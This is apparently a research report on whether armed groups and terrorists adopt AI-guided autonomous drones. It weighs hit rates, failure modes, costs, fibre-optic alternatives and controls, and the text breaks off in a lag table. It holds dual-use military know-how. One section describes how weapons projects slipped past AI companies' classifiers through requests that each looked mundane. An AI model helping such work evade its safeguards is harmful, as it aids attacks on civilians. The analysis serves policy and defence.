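Even a much smaller gain would be valuable to a group that is short of drones. If each attempt succeeds or fails independently, a 90 percent chance of at least one hit requires about 15 drones at a hit rate of 15 percent and two at 75 percent. Crude software that raised the rate only to 30 percent would cut the number to seven.

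Training a good pilot can bring a similar gain, but software brings it faster. CSIS found that soldiers could learn to use self-guiding drones in half an hour to a day. The software also still works when jamming makes a pilot's skill useless.

### Where does it fail?

Cluttered ground causes many of the failures. Heorhii Volkov, who commands a Ukrainian drone unit, told Euromaidan Press that the AI software makes mistakes around trees and can misidentify a puddle with a metallic sheen as a vehicle. When his unit attacked a hidden vehicle near a treeline, it switched the AI on only after the first hit. He found the AI most useful once a target was already burning and easy to see. Another pilot, Bohdan, said the software worked poorly against vehicles driving over uneven terrain.

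Bad weather can cause sensors to malfunction, and fast or camouflaged targets are difficult to track, according to a CSIS study. In the same study, CSIS reports that AI can see through decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye. Both can be true because software that has learned to spot one kind of decoy will spot it only until the enemy changes the decoy. CSIS stresses that recognition models therefore need constant new data from the battlefield.

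Some of these complaints are now out of date. Axe reports that Ukraine's AI-guided fixed-wing drones have repeatedly struck Russian supply convoys since the spring of 2026, so they can clearly hit vehicles on an open road. Targets in forests and on broken ground are probably still harder, since less of a half-hidden object is visible to the software.

Telling friend from foe is a harder problem. Lyuba Shipovich, who runs the Ukrainian organisation Dignitas, said in 2025 that troops generally avoided AI targeting close to the front, where a mistake could kill people on their own side. They used it mainly 40 to 120 kilometres away, against fixed targets such as radars and jamming stations. The Hornet's software looks for details such as Russian military number plates and the letters that Russian forces paint on their vehicles. It then shows possible targets to an operator, who confirms one.

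The Insider reports that if the Hornet loses contact, it selects a target and attacks by itself. It would then be an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition, although its users mostly treat it as semi-autonomous. Such attacks are hard to reconcile with a Small Wars Journal report that Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage, but practice may have changed faster than the rules.

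### The attack on Zaporizhzhia

On July 6, 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine, killing three people. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarizes a New York Times investigation, reports that Ukrainian drone experts, officials and forensic investigators believe the drones were fully autonomous. *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the drone that killed the three people was aiming for propane tanks but hit a wall and exploded before reaching them.

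Several observations support the Ukrainian conclusion. The drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which transmitted a radio signal, and the wrecks had cameras but no antenna through which an operator could have steered them. This rules out a pilot using radio, but not a pre-programmed drone, which needs no antenna either. The evidence that the drone was autonomous rather than pre-programmed comes from an unencrypted onboard computer. Ukrainian experts said it held images of the terrain for navigation, and code showing which kinds of target the drone had learned to recognise and attack.

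That evidence comes from one side in the war, and Russia has not acknowledged the incident. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, but the published pictures do not show the wreck of the one that killed the three civilians. Ukraine had recovered similar wreckage before July, though, so the evidence does not depend on a single drone, and onboard target selection seems likely.

The drones probably had less autonomy than "fully autonomous" suggests. Investigators think an operator programmed each one to fly to a particular place, such as the petrol station, and that the drone picked an object there. A lawyer for the Russian army could therefore argue that a person had already selected the target. The drones were also unreliable. Some failed to detonate, and it is unclear whether faulty navigation, steering or recognition sent the fatal one into the wall.

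Ukraine says that Russia had been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. On December 2, Russia struck Kyiv with drones that used autonomous guidance, according to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*. She adds that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator, but this doesn't establish that the drones over Kyiv chose their own targets. Russia has also begun sending dozens of expensive jet-powered drones by day, when they are less effective, and analysts think it does this to train and calibrate autonomous systems.

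Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said that Ukraine had tested, in strikes on occupied Crimea, a drone that chooses targets with no radio link, but had not mass-produced it (Kramer 2026, *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*). Fedorov is perhaps Ukraine's most prominent advocate of such weapons and had little reason to understate their progress.

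### The Swedish test

In January 2026 a small drone over a snowy Swedish test range detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive on it. Amir (2026) notes in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that the drone relied on a human-drawn map. People had also set the mission and its limits, and a standby pilot kept a live link throughout but never had to use it. These details come from InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом сам обрав ціль* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Amir's article.

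The Swedish company Scaleout supplied the AI and tested it at a demonstration event. The arms manufacturer BAE Systems Bofors publicised the event in a press release that did not mention the strike. A single success gives almost no information about how often the drone would succeed, and a snow-covered range with a few objects is a much easier scene than a village or a treeline.

The map makes recognition easier by limiting the software to targets inside an area that a person has marked as hostile. The software can still choose the wrong vehicle there, but not one in the next town. The operators at Zaporizhzhia reportedly achieved something similar by sending each drone to a particular site. In both cases, a person narrowed the choice enough for fairly simple software to make the final selection.

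A small actor with good local knowledge could narrow the choice in the same way. Almost every vehicle around an isolated army base belongs to the enemy, so the software would hardly need to tell friend from foe. That distinction would matter in a moving battle, especially in places such as the Sahel, where soldiers and insurgents often drive the same kinds of pickup truck.

### Why does reliability cost a small actor more?

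A small actor has far fewer flights to learn from. JNIM and the FLA (including its predecessors) carried out 235 drone attacks in total by mid-November 2026. At its claimed rate for 2025, Ukraine carried out that many about every two and a half hours. With so few flights, a group can't measure its weapon's hit rate precisely. If it flies ten drones at practice targets and seven hit, the true hit rate could be anywhere from about 35 to 93 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence. After 100 flights with 70 hits, the range would narrow to between 60 and 79 percent, but few groups can spare 100 aircraft for testing.

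Training data is a second difficulty. In August 2026 Ukraine opened a collection of about 5 million labelled battlefield images to its defence companies, according to The Insider, and no small actor has anything comparable. This handicap is smaller than it looks. CSIS found that Ukrainian developers preferred small models trained on modest datasets, and a group that faces one army in one region needs to recognise only a few kinds of vehicle. Keeping the software current is harder. When an opponent changes its camouflage or habits, a state can collect new images within days from its routine drone flights, while a group that attacks twice a month may not notice the change until several attacks have failed.

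Ukraine's first experience with ready-made guidance went badly. In March 2024, Ukrainian units began using AI-guided drones on a large scale. One company then sold them cheap guidance kits without training. The units configured the kits poorly and did not understand their limits, the drones performed badly, and by June interest had collapsed. This account comes from Viktor Sakharchuk, in an interview with Euromaidan Press. He runs a competing firm, so he had a reason to stress the value of training. But Bohdan and Volkov, who sell nothing, also found the software unfinished a year later.

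An armed group that bought such kits would be worse off than those soldiers, because it could hardly ask the manufacturer for help and would have no neighbouring units to consult. A group with state backing would be better off. The Houthis could presumably take a fault to Iranian engineers, whereas JNIM has no known sponsor.

Failures are also riskier for small actors than for armies. Ukrainian investigators recovered the code and images from drones that failed to explode at Zaporizhzhia, but Russia suffered little for it. If a cell in a European city left an intact drone behind, the police would have a record of its target and perhaps of its members. An insurgent group can also lose local support if its drone targets the wrong people, and it can't blame a pilot for the mistake.

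A drone that flies without a radio link sends back no video. Its owners may never learn why it missed, and they get no footage of a successful strike to publish. Groups such as the FLA, which release footage of their strikes, value that material. Terminal guidance reduces this problem because the pilot can watch until the link breaks.

### Can attackers of civilians tolerate the errors?

Fishman argues that terrorists can accept less precision than an army. The argument is based on three practical problems with autonomous weapons: imprecise targeting, the waste of an expensive system when it fails, and the political and moral damage from destroying the wrong thing. Fishman thinks these problems generally restrain states more than terrorists, who often attack unprotected places with cheap weapons. Writing mostly in late 2024, Fishman concedes that such tools may not be ready for the front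 in Ukraine but thinks they could be disastrous in a civilian setting.

The Zaporizhzhia strike is evidence for Fishman's view. The drone missed its target but still killed three people, which an army attacking fuel tanks would consider a failure but an attacker trying to kill people indiscriminately would consider a success.

But the argument covers only one kind of error. A weapon can hit the wrong person, or it can fail to work at all because it crashes on the way, loses its bearings or does not explode. Someone who attacks a crowd may not mind hitting the wrong person, but still needs the weapon to work, and several drones at Zaporizhzhia failed to work even with the support of a state's engineers. If each drone works one time in five, someone with a single drone will fail four times in five, while a group that launches five has about a two-in-three chance that at least one will work,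 provided they fail independently. A shared software fault would make them fail together, which would lower the odds.

Many small actors also tolerate less of the first kind of error than the argument assumes. Fishman points out that many groups calibrate their violence carefully, and he expects AI to matter mainly by letting small groups use violence discriminately from a distance. That conflicts with the assumption that they can do without precision because any victim will do. An imprecise weapon is useless for killing a chosen official, and assassination is one of the clearest reasons for a small group to want autonomy. The Provisional IRA counted avoiding civilian deaths among its measures of success, and insurgents who tax and recruit in the villages they fight over have a similar interest. Such groups would want nearly as much reliability as an army does, but they lack an army's means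 of getting it.

The tolerance argument therefore holds best for a group that wants to kill indiscriminately, has several drones to lose and does not depend on the people near the target. Among groups with drone experience, Islamic State's branches come closest to this description. The argument is weaker for most insurgents and cartels. A lone attacker may care just as little who dies, but usually has only one or two aircraft and one chance, so a weapon that often fails to reach its target is a poor choice.

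## Why would a capable group still prefer a human pilot or a bomb?

A group that could build an autonomous drone would often hit more targets by spending the same money on piloted ones. Development takes aircraft, money and skilled people before the new weapon hits anything, and the result may be no better than a trained pilot. Jamming strengthens the case for autonomy, as does AI, which makes the software cheaper to develop.

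### The cost of a failed experiment

CSIS argues in its 2026 brief on AI and terrorism that terrorist groups are mostly conservative about weapons because failure does them so much harm. A group whose new bomb fails to explode has wasted scarce money and time and embarrassed itself in front of its supporters. A mistake can also expose members, lead to the loss of a safe haven or provoke the state into retaliating. Even a successful experiment is dangerous, because testing gives informers and surveillance more to notice. Most groups therefore stay with cheap, dependable weapons, so a new one has to be better than those, not merely functional.

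According to the brief's main figure, guns and several types of bombs accounted for more than 80 percent of terrorist attacks in the last decade. This shows how dominant the old weapons are but not why, since the figure would be the same whether groups had weighed up the alternatives and rejected them or never had a choice. The figure may also understate innovation, because a database that sorts attacks by weapon could well record a bomb dropped from a drone as a bomb.

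Hezbollah is a better test because its money, experienced drone staff and Iranian help gave it a choice. The Institute for the Study of War's *Hezbollah’s Pivot to FPV Drones Requires Israeli Overmatch* (2026) suggests that decades of reliance on rockets and anti-tank missiles discouraged the group's senior commanders from investing in small drones. Hezbollah was flying FPV drones by June 2024 but used few of them. It made cheap, precise drones a priority only after Israel defeated it that autumn and the fall of the Syrian government in December cut its main smuggling route.

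The change was fast once it began. Long War Journal's *Israeli forces face challenges as Hezbollah ramps up use of FPV drones* (2026) reports that Hezbollah's own newspaper claimed the group had converted a large arsenal of attack drones to fibre-optic control in the 15 months after the ceasefire of November 2024. The Insider's *An unmanned army* counts 214 FPV attacks inside Lebanon between March and July 2026, about a fifth of Hezbollah's attacks there, compared with none in October and November 2024.

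David Gendelman, an Israeli military analyst, told The Insider that Hezbollah adopts such weapons quickly because it is small and has little bureaucracy. The Israeli army had studied the war in Ukraine for years and written guidelines, but had put almost none of them into practice before the fighting resumed. This seems to contradict the Institute for the Study of War's account of inertia, but both could be right, since Hezbollah took a long time to decide that it needed small drones and then adopted them quickly.

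Hezbollah also took little technical risk, because Ukraine and Russia had already shown that the weapon worked. This fits the CSIS argument that groups will adopt technology that companies already sell or that states have proven, so the argument explains a delay better than a permanent refusal. If terminal guidance keeps working in Ukraine, a conservative group will have less reason to avoid it.

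### How much pressure is there to change?

Armed groups in the Sahel have had little reason to seek jam-resistant weapons. Of the 245 drone incidents that Lyammouri and Milnes documented there, only ten involved any interception, jamming or missile fire by the defenders. A full air defence system was involved only at Gao, and jamming was reported only at Aguelhok. In another 18 cases, defenders shot at the drones with small arms or from aircraft, and only five of those cases ended with a confirmed shootdown. Even at the four military sites where governments had invested most, no counter-drone system seems to have engaged the attackers.

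The record probably understates jamming because it includes only reported attacks, and a drone that lost its signal and fell in the desert may never have made the news. But Lyammouri and Milnes also found no public evidence of dedicated counter-drone equipment at any forward military position in the region. Pilots attacking these positions can usually expect to keep their link throughout the attack, so terminal guidance would help them only when terrain blocks the signal or they lack skill.

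These groups may also have few drones to spare for development. Lyammouri and Milnes judge that a shortage of drones limits the groups more than a lack of ability, since they have already demonstrated every advanced tactic but use none in volume. This judgement relies on a model based partly on Ukrainian data about how many drones training uses up, and nobody outside the groups has counted their drones. But JNIM's preference for reusable drones is consistent with a shortage.

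These groups may also gain more from coordinating drones with ground fighters than from improving the drones' guidance. In Lyammouri and Milnes's simulation, attacks that combined drones with fighters made up 16 percent of attacks on military bases but caused 65 percent of the expected casualties, because the fighters often carried on even when defenders stopped the drone. The simulation's success rates are assumptions, so the exact share is uncertain.

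The old methods are also working. Associated Press' *What to know about the conflict in Mali* (2026), which covers Mali and the surrounding region, reports that militant attacks killed 3,435 people in the first seven months of 2026, 35 percent more than in the same months of 2024. According to ACLED, JNIM fighters overran an army camp at Kouakourou in central Mali in July and shot down a helicopter the next day. A group that is succeeding with these methods has little reason to move its best technicians to an uncertain project.

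### Why choose a cable over software?

Hezbollah has faced much more pressure, because Israel has advanced jammers and jamming is one of the most effective defences against ordinary drones, as the Washington Examiner's *New Hezbollah FPV drone danger causes alarm in Israel* notes. Hezbollah responded with fibre-optic drones, which the Institute for the Study of War found it used in most of its recent FPV strikes. The institute also found that FPV attacks caused the majority of Israeli military deaths in Lebanon between the ceasefire of April 16, 2026 and the middle of June. Israel had tested more than 100 countermeasures by August, but the drones still threatened its troops (Crissy, 2026, *Israel tested over 100 countermeasures, but Hezbollah FPV drones still threaten troops*).

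The FLA has also used cable since July 2025, with far fewer resources, according to Counter Extremism Project's *Sahel Monitoring July 2025* (2025). Nobody has shown that either group uses onboard guidance in its FPV drones.

| | Fibre-optic control | Onboard guidance |
|---|---|---|
| What the group must change | The drone's link; pilots fly much as before | The drone's software, followed by a long period of testing |
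| Who steers at the end | The pilot | The software |
| Video of the hit | Yes | Often lost if jammers cut the link |
| Pilots needed | One for each drone in the air | As many for terminal guidance, though for less time; far fewer if the software also picks targets |
| Main limits | The length of the cable and the number of pilots | Hidden or moving targets, and errors nobody can correct |
| Confirmed use by small actors | FLA, Hezbollah, some Latin American groups | None |

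A fibre-optic cable protects a drone from jamming and lets the group keep its pilots, its video and its control over the target. If it doesn't work the first time, a mechanic can usually see why. FDD's *FPV Drones Are the Logical Evolution of Hezbollah’s Warfighting Doctrine* (2026), from a Washington think tank, describes piloted FPV drones as a "maximum return on investment" for Hezbollah and calls them "virtually unstoppable" when fitted with fibre-optic control. "Virtually unstoppable" is an exaggeration, because soldiers can still shoot the drones down or catch them in nets, but the cable does defeat jamming, which onboard guidance would also be meant to overcome.

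Lyammouri and Milnes expect something similar in the Sahel. Fibre-optic drones account for under 2 percent of attacks there, presumably because so few defenders use jamming. If governments buy better defences, they expect groups to use more fibre-optic drones, launch more drones at once, keep some for scouting and combine drones with ground assaults more often. None of these responses requires software that can recognise a target.

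One problem that cable leaves and autonomy could solve is the danger to pilots, who have to stay within the cable's reach while they fly. A senior Israeli officer told The Jerusalem Post (*Hezbollah uses drones to prevent further IDF incursions into Lebanon*) that the only way to succeed was to hunt down and kill the drone operators. Operators of a drone that found its own target could leave before it struck. But the Institute for the Study of War estimates that Hezbollah can train a new operator in around two months and does not consider operators a bottleneck, so Hezbollah can probably bear these losses for now.

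The other problem is the number of pilots. Hezbollah has an estimated 90 to 100 trained operators in southern Lebanon. In November 2026 Israel was reinforcing its positions against attacks by dozens or even hundreds of drones, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Israel Fortifies Defenses Against 'Swarms of Hezbollah Drones'* (2026). To fly hundreds of FPV drones at once, Hezbollah would need more pilots, drones that follow pre-set routes to fixed positions, or autonomy. So far its "swarming" attacks have typically involved a few drones arriving a short time apart, each with its own operator.

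Naharnet's *Hezbollah shifts to guerrilla tactics, drone warfare ahead of potential Israeli incursion* (2026) reports, citing a Lebanese newspaper, that Hezbollah has split its fighters into small cells and plans to keep relying heavily on drones and improvised bombs. The group has also reportedly stopped using communication networks that Israel can intercept. Cable-guided drones also suit that policy, because their pilots do not transmit a radio signal.

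Gendelman expects nets, shotguns, interceptor drones and other countermeasures to eventually neutralise most of the FPV threat. Even this would give Hezbollah only a weak reason to switch to autonomous drones, because a net stops a drone whether a person or a computer is steering it.

### A worked choice

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a group can spend 100 units of money. A piloted drone costs 1 unit and hits its target 30 percent of the time, so the group can buy 100 and expect 30 hits.

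The group could instead try to develop an autonomous drone. Development costs 60 units and has a 50 percent chance of succeeding. Each finished drone costs 1.2 units and hits its target 50 percent of the time. If development fails, the group spends its remaining budget on piloted drones.

- **If the project works,** the remaining 40 units buy about 33 autonomous drones, which score about 17 hits.
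- **If it fails,** the 40 units buy 40 piloted drones, which score 12 hits.

The two outcomes average about 14 hits, less than half of what the group would get from piloted drones alone. Even guaranteed success would yield only 17, mainly because development costs leave too little money to buy enough of the better drones to make up the difference.

Now suppose AI cuts the cost of the project to 10 units and raises its chance of success to 80 percent. The group has 90 units left. If the project works, they buy 75 autonomous drones, which score about 38 hits. If it fails, the group gets 27 hits. The average is about 35 hits. The table shows what happens when AI changes only one of the two figures.

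| Invented case | Hits from piloted drones alone | Expected hits with the project |
|---|---|---|
| Project costs 60, works half the time | 30 | 14 |
| Costs 60, works 80 percent of the time | 30 | 16 |
| Costs 10, works half the time | 30 | 32 |
| Costs 10, works 80 percent of the time | 30 | 35 |

Cheaper development accounts for most of the improvement. It also weakens the case for conservatism, since the group now loses only three hits out of 30 if a project fails. But the gain is only five extra hits, and a commander with other worries might reasonably decide not to pursue it.

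If jamming lowers the hit rate of piloted drones but doesn't affect autonomous ones, the expensive project is worthwhile only once the piloted rate falls from 30 percent to below about 10 percent. The cheap project is worthwhile whenever the piloted rate is below about 37 percent, so it is justified even without jamming.

The group could also buy fibre-optic drones. Suppose these cost 1.5 units each and hit 30 percent of the time however strong the jamming is. The budget then buys about 67 drones, enough for about 20 hits. Even if jamming has made radio-controlled drones almost useless, the group could expect only about 12 hits from the expensive autonomous project, assuming it bought fibre-optic drones after a failure. It could expect about 34 from the cheap project. In this example, fibre-optic drones are the best answer to heavy jamming until AI makes the software cheap, which matches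 what Hezbollah and the FLA have done so far.

Budget size matters for the same reason, because the group pays for development once, however many drones it builds. With the expensive project and no jamming, autonomy becomes worthwhile at a budget of about 370 units, nearly four times what this group has. An army that builds millions of drones can easily spread the cost over enough of them. A militia could do so over several years, but only if its opponents didn't change their vehicles or camouflage enough to make the software obsolete.

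The result also depends on the hit rates. CSIS's study of Ukraine estimates success rates of roughly 15 percent without AI guidance and 75 percent with it. At those rates, the expensive project yields about 16 hits and the cheap one about 48, compared with 15 without AI guidance. The success rates come from a state's drones on a heavily jammed front, so a militia should expect a smaller advantage. Still, a group facing jammers as strong as Russia's could sensibly reach a different decision from JNIM's.

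### What the sum leaves out

The example assumes that every hit is equally valuable and that money is the only cost. Groups also care about whom they hit, who sees the attack, and how much secrecy and support they lose.

Many leaders want a person to choose the target. Hezbollah uses reconnaissance drones to find targets, and a commander approves each strike before the attack drone flies. The Institute for the Study of War treats this as a weakness, because the target may move before the drone launches. But the procedure also lets Hezbollah's leaders decide whom they kill, which matters to a party with seats in parliament during a ceasefire negotiation. In a discussion of biological weapons, CSIS points out that even the Islamic State would not want to harm large numbers of its own supporters. This motive is probably much weaker for autonomous drones, because a single drone that hits the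 wrong car does far less damage.

Ideology probably does little to discourage groups from using autonomous weapons. Broekaert and Clarke report that Salafi-jihadists generally regard technology as morally neutral, whoever developed it. Far-right extremists are more suspicious of technology companies and tend to prefer their own innovations, which might discourage them from using commercial AI but not a weapon they had built themselves.

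Piloted drones are mostly better for propaganda, because a drone that flies without a link sends back no footage to publish. When Hezbollah sends several drones at one target, the later ones film the damage done by the earlier ones. The Algemeiner's *Evolving Drone War in Southern Lebanon Increasingly Defines Israel-Hezbollah Fight* describes both sides as fighting their drone war "on camera".

Broekaert and Clarke, by contrast, argue that an attack with home-made drones and open-source AI could have spectacular propaganda value. The first group to use a "killer robot" would make headlines around the world. But video rarely shows whether software or a pilot steered a drone, so a group could get much of that publicity by attacking with a piloted drone and claiming it was autonomous.

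Some groups also have members who are willing to die. A suicide attacker can recognise a target, wait for a better moment and change the plan, while autonomous software would have to do all of this from a camera image. CSIS lists suicide bombings among the methods that remain attractive because they work, and one killed Mali's defence minister in April 2026. Recruiting suicide attackers takes time and trust, and each can attack only once, but a group that already has volunteers gains less from a weapon that replaces them. Autonomy should therefore appeal more to groups that want to reach guarded targets but refuse to sacrifice their own members, as the Provisional IRA did.

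People who want mass killing for its own sake have the fewest reasons to keep a human in control. CSIS notes that the "nihilistic violent extremists" recently described by the FBI have no constituents to offend. But many of them act alone or in small networks, and developing autonomy makes the least financial sense for them. Someone who can afford two drones would have to spread the development cost over just those two, so autonomy would be worthwhile only if the software were nearly free and worked without trials.

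## How much have laws, supply controls and policing held groups back?

Laws, supply controls and policing have deprived some groups of drones, money and members, but they probably explain little of why groups that already fly drones have no autonomous ones. Piloted drones spread under the same controls. ACLED's year-end review found 58 groups that first attacked with drones in 2025, eight years after the UN Security Council condemned the flow of drones to terrorist groups. A control can explain the lack of autonomous weapons only if it makes autonomy harder to obtain than a pilot. Most controls don't, because they target aircraft, explosives and people, which piloted and autonomous drones both need.

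This check doesn't work for lone attackers and small cells, who have rarely used drones of any kind. Policing could be keeping them from using either drones or autonomous weapons.

### China's clampdown on drone parts

The best evidence that a supply control can hurt an armed group comes from Myanmar. Resistance groups there bought Chinese farm and camera drones online and brought them in across the Chinese and Thai borders. They probably dropped more than 20,000 bombs during Operation 1027 (Arnold 2026, *How Myanmar's War Became the World's Second Biggest Drone Fight*), so they needed a large and steady supply. In September 2024 the military government asked China to block exports of drones and parts to its opponents, and it reportedly ordered the arrest of people who sold or imported them at home. China began to clamp down that November. Describing the result in DW's *Myanmar's armed rebel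 groups lose edge in drone warfare*, Su Mon Thant, who wrote ACLED's study of the air war, said the army could order a thousand drones from China at once while the resistance groups were trying to get two in three months.

It is hard to say how much this contributed to the decline in the resistance's drone attacks, because the army was installing better jammers at the same time. ACLED attributes the doubling of drone prices partly to inflation and the fall of Myanmar's currency. But it gives the prices in dollars, which should remove much of the currency effect, so scarcity was probably an important cause.

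The clampdown is a poor explanation for the lack of new techniques. Arnold thinks the resistance's innovation had already levelled off during 2024, before China acted, and that "a certain complacency" had set in. A shortage of parts may have made it harder to start innovating again afterwards.

Few other governments could do what China did. China makes most of the world's small drones, shares a long border with Myanmar, and wanted to protect its investments there from the army's collapse. Nobody has comparable control over the drones that reach the Sahel. Formal sanctions can also be evaded. In *European components used to harden Myanmar weaponised drones* (2025), Conflict Armament Research reported that European anti-jamming modules had reached Myanmar's army despite an EU ban on such exports. It found that a company on the Chinese border had signed a commitment that nobody would use the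 modules for military purposes, then diverted them within weeks. This case doesn't show that component controls are useless, because an army with powerful friends can get such goods more easily than a rebel group can.

Shortages could push a group towards autonomy or away from it. In the invented example, a group with 100 units to spend got about 18 percent more hits by developing an autonomous drone cheaply than by using only piloted drones. If a shortage doubles the price of the aircraft but not of the guidance or its development, that advantage grows to about 27 percent, because each wasted aircraft costs more. If development also costs twice as much, because the trials use up aircraft, the advantage shrinks to about 13 percent. Controls on drones and their parts therefore don't clearly hold back autonomous weapons more than piloted ones.

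### UN measures and arms licences

In August 2017 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2370, urging states to cooperate in keeping weapons from terrorists. The Council condemned the flow of drones and their components to Islamic State, al-Qaeda and criminals. It also repeated an older decision that states must not supply terrorists with weapons, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Urges Greater Collective Effort to Prevent Terrorists from Acquiring Weapons* (2017). That decision has less effect on drones, since most of the drones these groups use are sold as ordinary consumer goods.

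In December 2023 the UN Security Council's Counter-Terrorism Committee adopted the Abu Dhabi Guiding Principles on terrorist use of drones. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Security Council Counter-Terrorism Committee Adopts the Abu Dhabi Guiding Principles* (2023) calls them the first UN document of their kind. CTED, the committee's expert staff, had planned them as non-binding guidance.

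No one has shown that these efforts did much to slow the spread of drones, though drones might have spread faster without them. Jean-Philippe Morange, a senior legal officer at the UN's CTED, said in July 2026 that strategies and technologies against drones remained limited, and that states were relying on a patchwork of aviation, criminal and security laws (CTED's *Addressing the Growing Threat of Terrorist Use of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026)). That September the Security Council again expressed concern about terrorists' increasing misuse of drones, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council voices concern over evolving nature of terrorist attacks* (2026). The Danish Institute for International Studies' *Non-state armed groups in the sky* argues that global regulation fails to deal with the security risks of civilian drones.

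Governments license the export of finished weapons such as guided missiles and military drones, so a militia can't order a Harpy or a Kargu-2 as it can order a farm drone. The UN's counter-terrorism office and Conflict Armament Research consulted states in 2022 and 2023 about how armed groups get drones. Their *Global Report on the Acquisition, Weaponization and Deployment of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2024) concluded that groups rely mainly on commercial sources and that advanced military capabilities are beyond many of them. Only 21 states answered the questions about acquisition, but these conclusions fit the record of individual groups.

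Arms licensing therefore restricts autonomous weapons more than piloted drones. Licensing makes it hard to buy a ready-made weapon that finds its own target, unless a state sponsor supplies one. It does much less to stop a group from building such a weapon out of commercial parts. UNOCT and Conflict Armament Research found that some groups were trying to set up local industries to modify and improve their drones.

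### Breaking up buying networks

Police and prosecutors have repeatedly pursued the people who buy drones and parts for armed groups. In December 2015 an American airstrike in Syria killed Siful Sujan, one of two Bangladeshi brothers who had moved money and equipment for Islamic State, and police arrested associates in Britain and Bangladesh. Islamic State first killed people with a drone ten months later, and by the following spring it was bombing at its fastest rate. The arrests may have delayed these attacks but didn't prevent them, because the group had many other suppliers.

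In July 2024 Spanish and German police arrested four men suspected of buying drone parts for Hezbollah. By 2026 Hezbollah was carrying out far more drone attacks in Lebanon than before. The increase is weak evidence that the arrests had little value, because most of it came from FPV drones, and investigators suspected the men of buying engines and other parts for larger aircraft.

Court cases can't show how many networks never formed because people feared prison. That fear, however strong, probably limits autonomy less than it limits ordinary drones, because investigators often find networks through shipments and payments, and guidance software requires few of either.

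### Flight limits built into drones

DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the consumer drone market, began building location limits into its drones in 2013, mainly to keep hobbyists away from places such as airports. In late February 2017 it also created no-fly zones over large parts of Iraq and Syria, where Islamic State was attaching bombs to consumer drones. Engadget's *DJI grounded its drones in Iraq and Syria to lock out extremists* (2017) reports that a security analyst noticed the new zones. They may have grounded some drones but clearly not the whole fleet, because Islamic State's drone bombing still peaked that spring and collapsed only later in the year, when the group also lost Mosul.

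DJI has since abandoned hard limits of this kind. It changed its system in Europe in early 2024 and in the United States in early 2025. On November 17, 2025, DJI (2025) announced that all its remaining no-fly zones worldwide would become "Enhanced Warning Zones". A pilot who tries to take off in one now gets a prominent warning but can still fly. DroneDJ's *DJI's global drone geofencing update puts pilots in charge* (2025) explains that the company's maps often did not match local law, so they blocked emergency crews and businesses with official permission to fly. American critics said that DJI was dropping a major safety measure. DJI replied that the system had always been a tool for education, not enforcement.

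Europe provides a rough test of how much the limits had achieved. Europol reported no terrorist drone attacks in the EU in 2025. If the limits had been the main thing stopping such attacks, some should have appeared after 2024. A modest effect could go unnoticed in one year with only 45 attacks of any kind, but a large one seems unlikely.

Location limits also applied equally to piloted and autonomous flight, so removing them should not change which of the two a group chooses.

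### Police work against cells

Policing is probably the most effective control on cells and individuals in countries with strong police forces. Authorities foiled almost half of the attacks that Europol counted for 2025, and police stopped the drone plotters in Nashville and Antwerp before they could attack.

Policing should also hinder autonomous weapons more than simpler ones, because developing them takes longer and is more visible. Suppose a cell has a 10 percent chance of being discovered in each month of preparation. The chance that police have found it is about 27 percent after three months and about 72 percent after a year. The monthly figure is invented, and the real risk varies widely between countries and between careful and careless plotters. But if the risk is roughly constant, a project that needs a year of trials is far more likely to expose the cell than buying a camera drone.

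Policing helps to explain why a cell in Europe has no autonomous drone. It hardly applies to insurgents and cartels with territory, which are the groups best able to build one, because they can prepare for a year without much risk of arrest.

### Safeguards at AI companies

Only AI companies' controls act directly on the writing of guidance software. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had recently added classifiers, programs that scan traffic to its models, to detect and block work on weapons and high-yield explosives. Small actors had gone without autonomous weapons for years before that, so the classifiers can't explain the past record, though they could make a difference from now on.

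The evidence on how much AI companies' safeguards and account bans have held groups back is mixed. Anthropic's older safeguards blocked many but not all of the Yemeni weapons cell's requests. The company then banned the cell's accounts, but the cell kept its offline tools, so Anthropic's statement that banning every account it could link to an actor "shut down the whole operation" is too strong in this case. A ban is more useful early in a project, before the users have what they need. The Russian team may have been at that stage, but nobody has reported what it did after losing its accounts.

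Innocent and dangerous requests often look the same. Helping a farmer's drone hold its course in wind takes much the same engineering as steadying a weapon, and Anthropic accepts that its classifiers "will be imperfect" for this reason. The problem is worse because weapons makers are rare. Suppose a company receives a million requests for help with flight software, 100 of them from people building weapons (these numbers are invented). A classifier that catches 90 percent of the dangerous requests and wrongly flags 1 percent of the innocent ones would flag 90 dangerous requests and about 10,000 innocent ones, so fewer than one in 100 flagged requests would be dangerous. The company would have to block thousands of innocent requests or let more of the dangerous ones through.

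Reviewing an account's whole history makes the judgement easier, because a pattern can reveal what a single request doesn't. Anthropic found the Yemeni and Russian projects through internal investigations of this kind. Even then, some work looks harmless at every step. A Russian procurement manager used Claude to buy goods with both civilian and military uses, probably for defence customers. Anthropic notes that the price requests, tender documents and supplier searches each seemed "individually mundane". A small group's questions about cameras and batteries would seem just as ordinary.

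Open-weight models are outside these safeguards. But the open model in Anthropic's September tests almost never hit a moving vehicle, so a group that wants help with such targets still does better with a closed model, where it risks being noticed and banned. Someone training ordinary pilots does not face this obstacle, and it will last only until open models catch up.

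## How long do new weapons take to reach small actors?

Small actors took roughly a year to copy the last two weapons that spread from the war in Ukraine, FPV attack drones and fibre-optic drones. Ukraine began using terminal guidance on a large scale in 2025, so the lack of confirmed use by small actors as of December 2026 is not yet unusual.

Each lag below is the time from an army's first regular use of a weapon, or the weapon's first sale to the public, to its first known use by a small actor.

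| Weapon | Regular military use or public sale | First known use by a small actor | Spread among small actors | Lag to first use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-controlled bombs | 1941 | Early 1970s | Standard among insurgents in Iraq by the mid-2000s | About 30 years |
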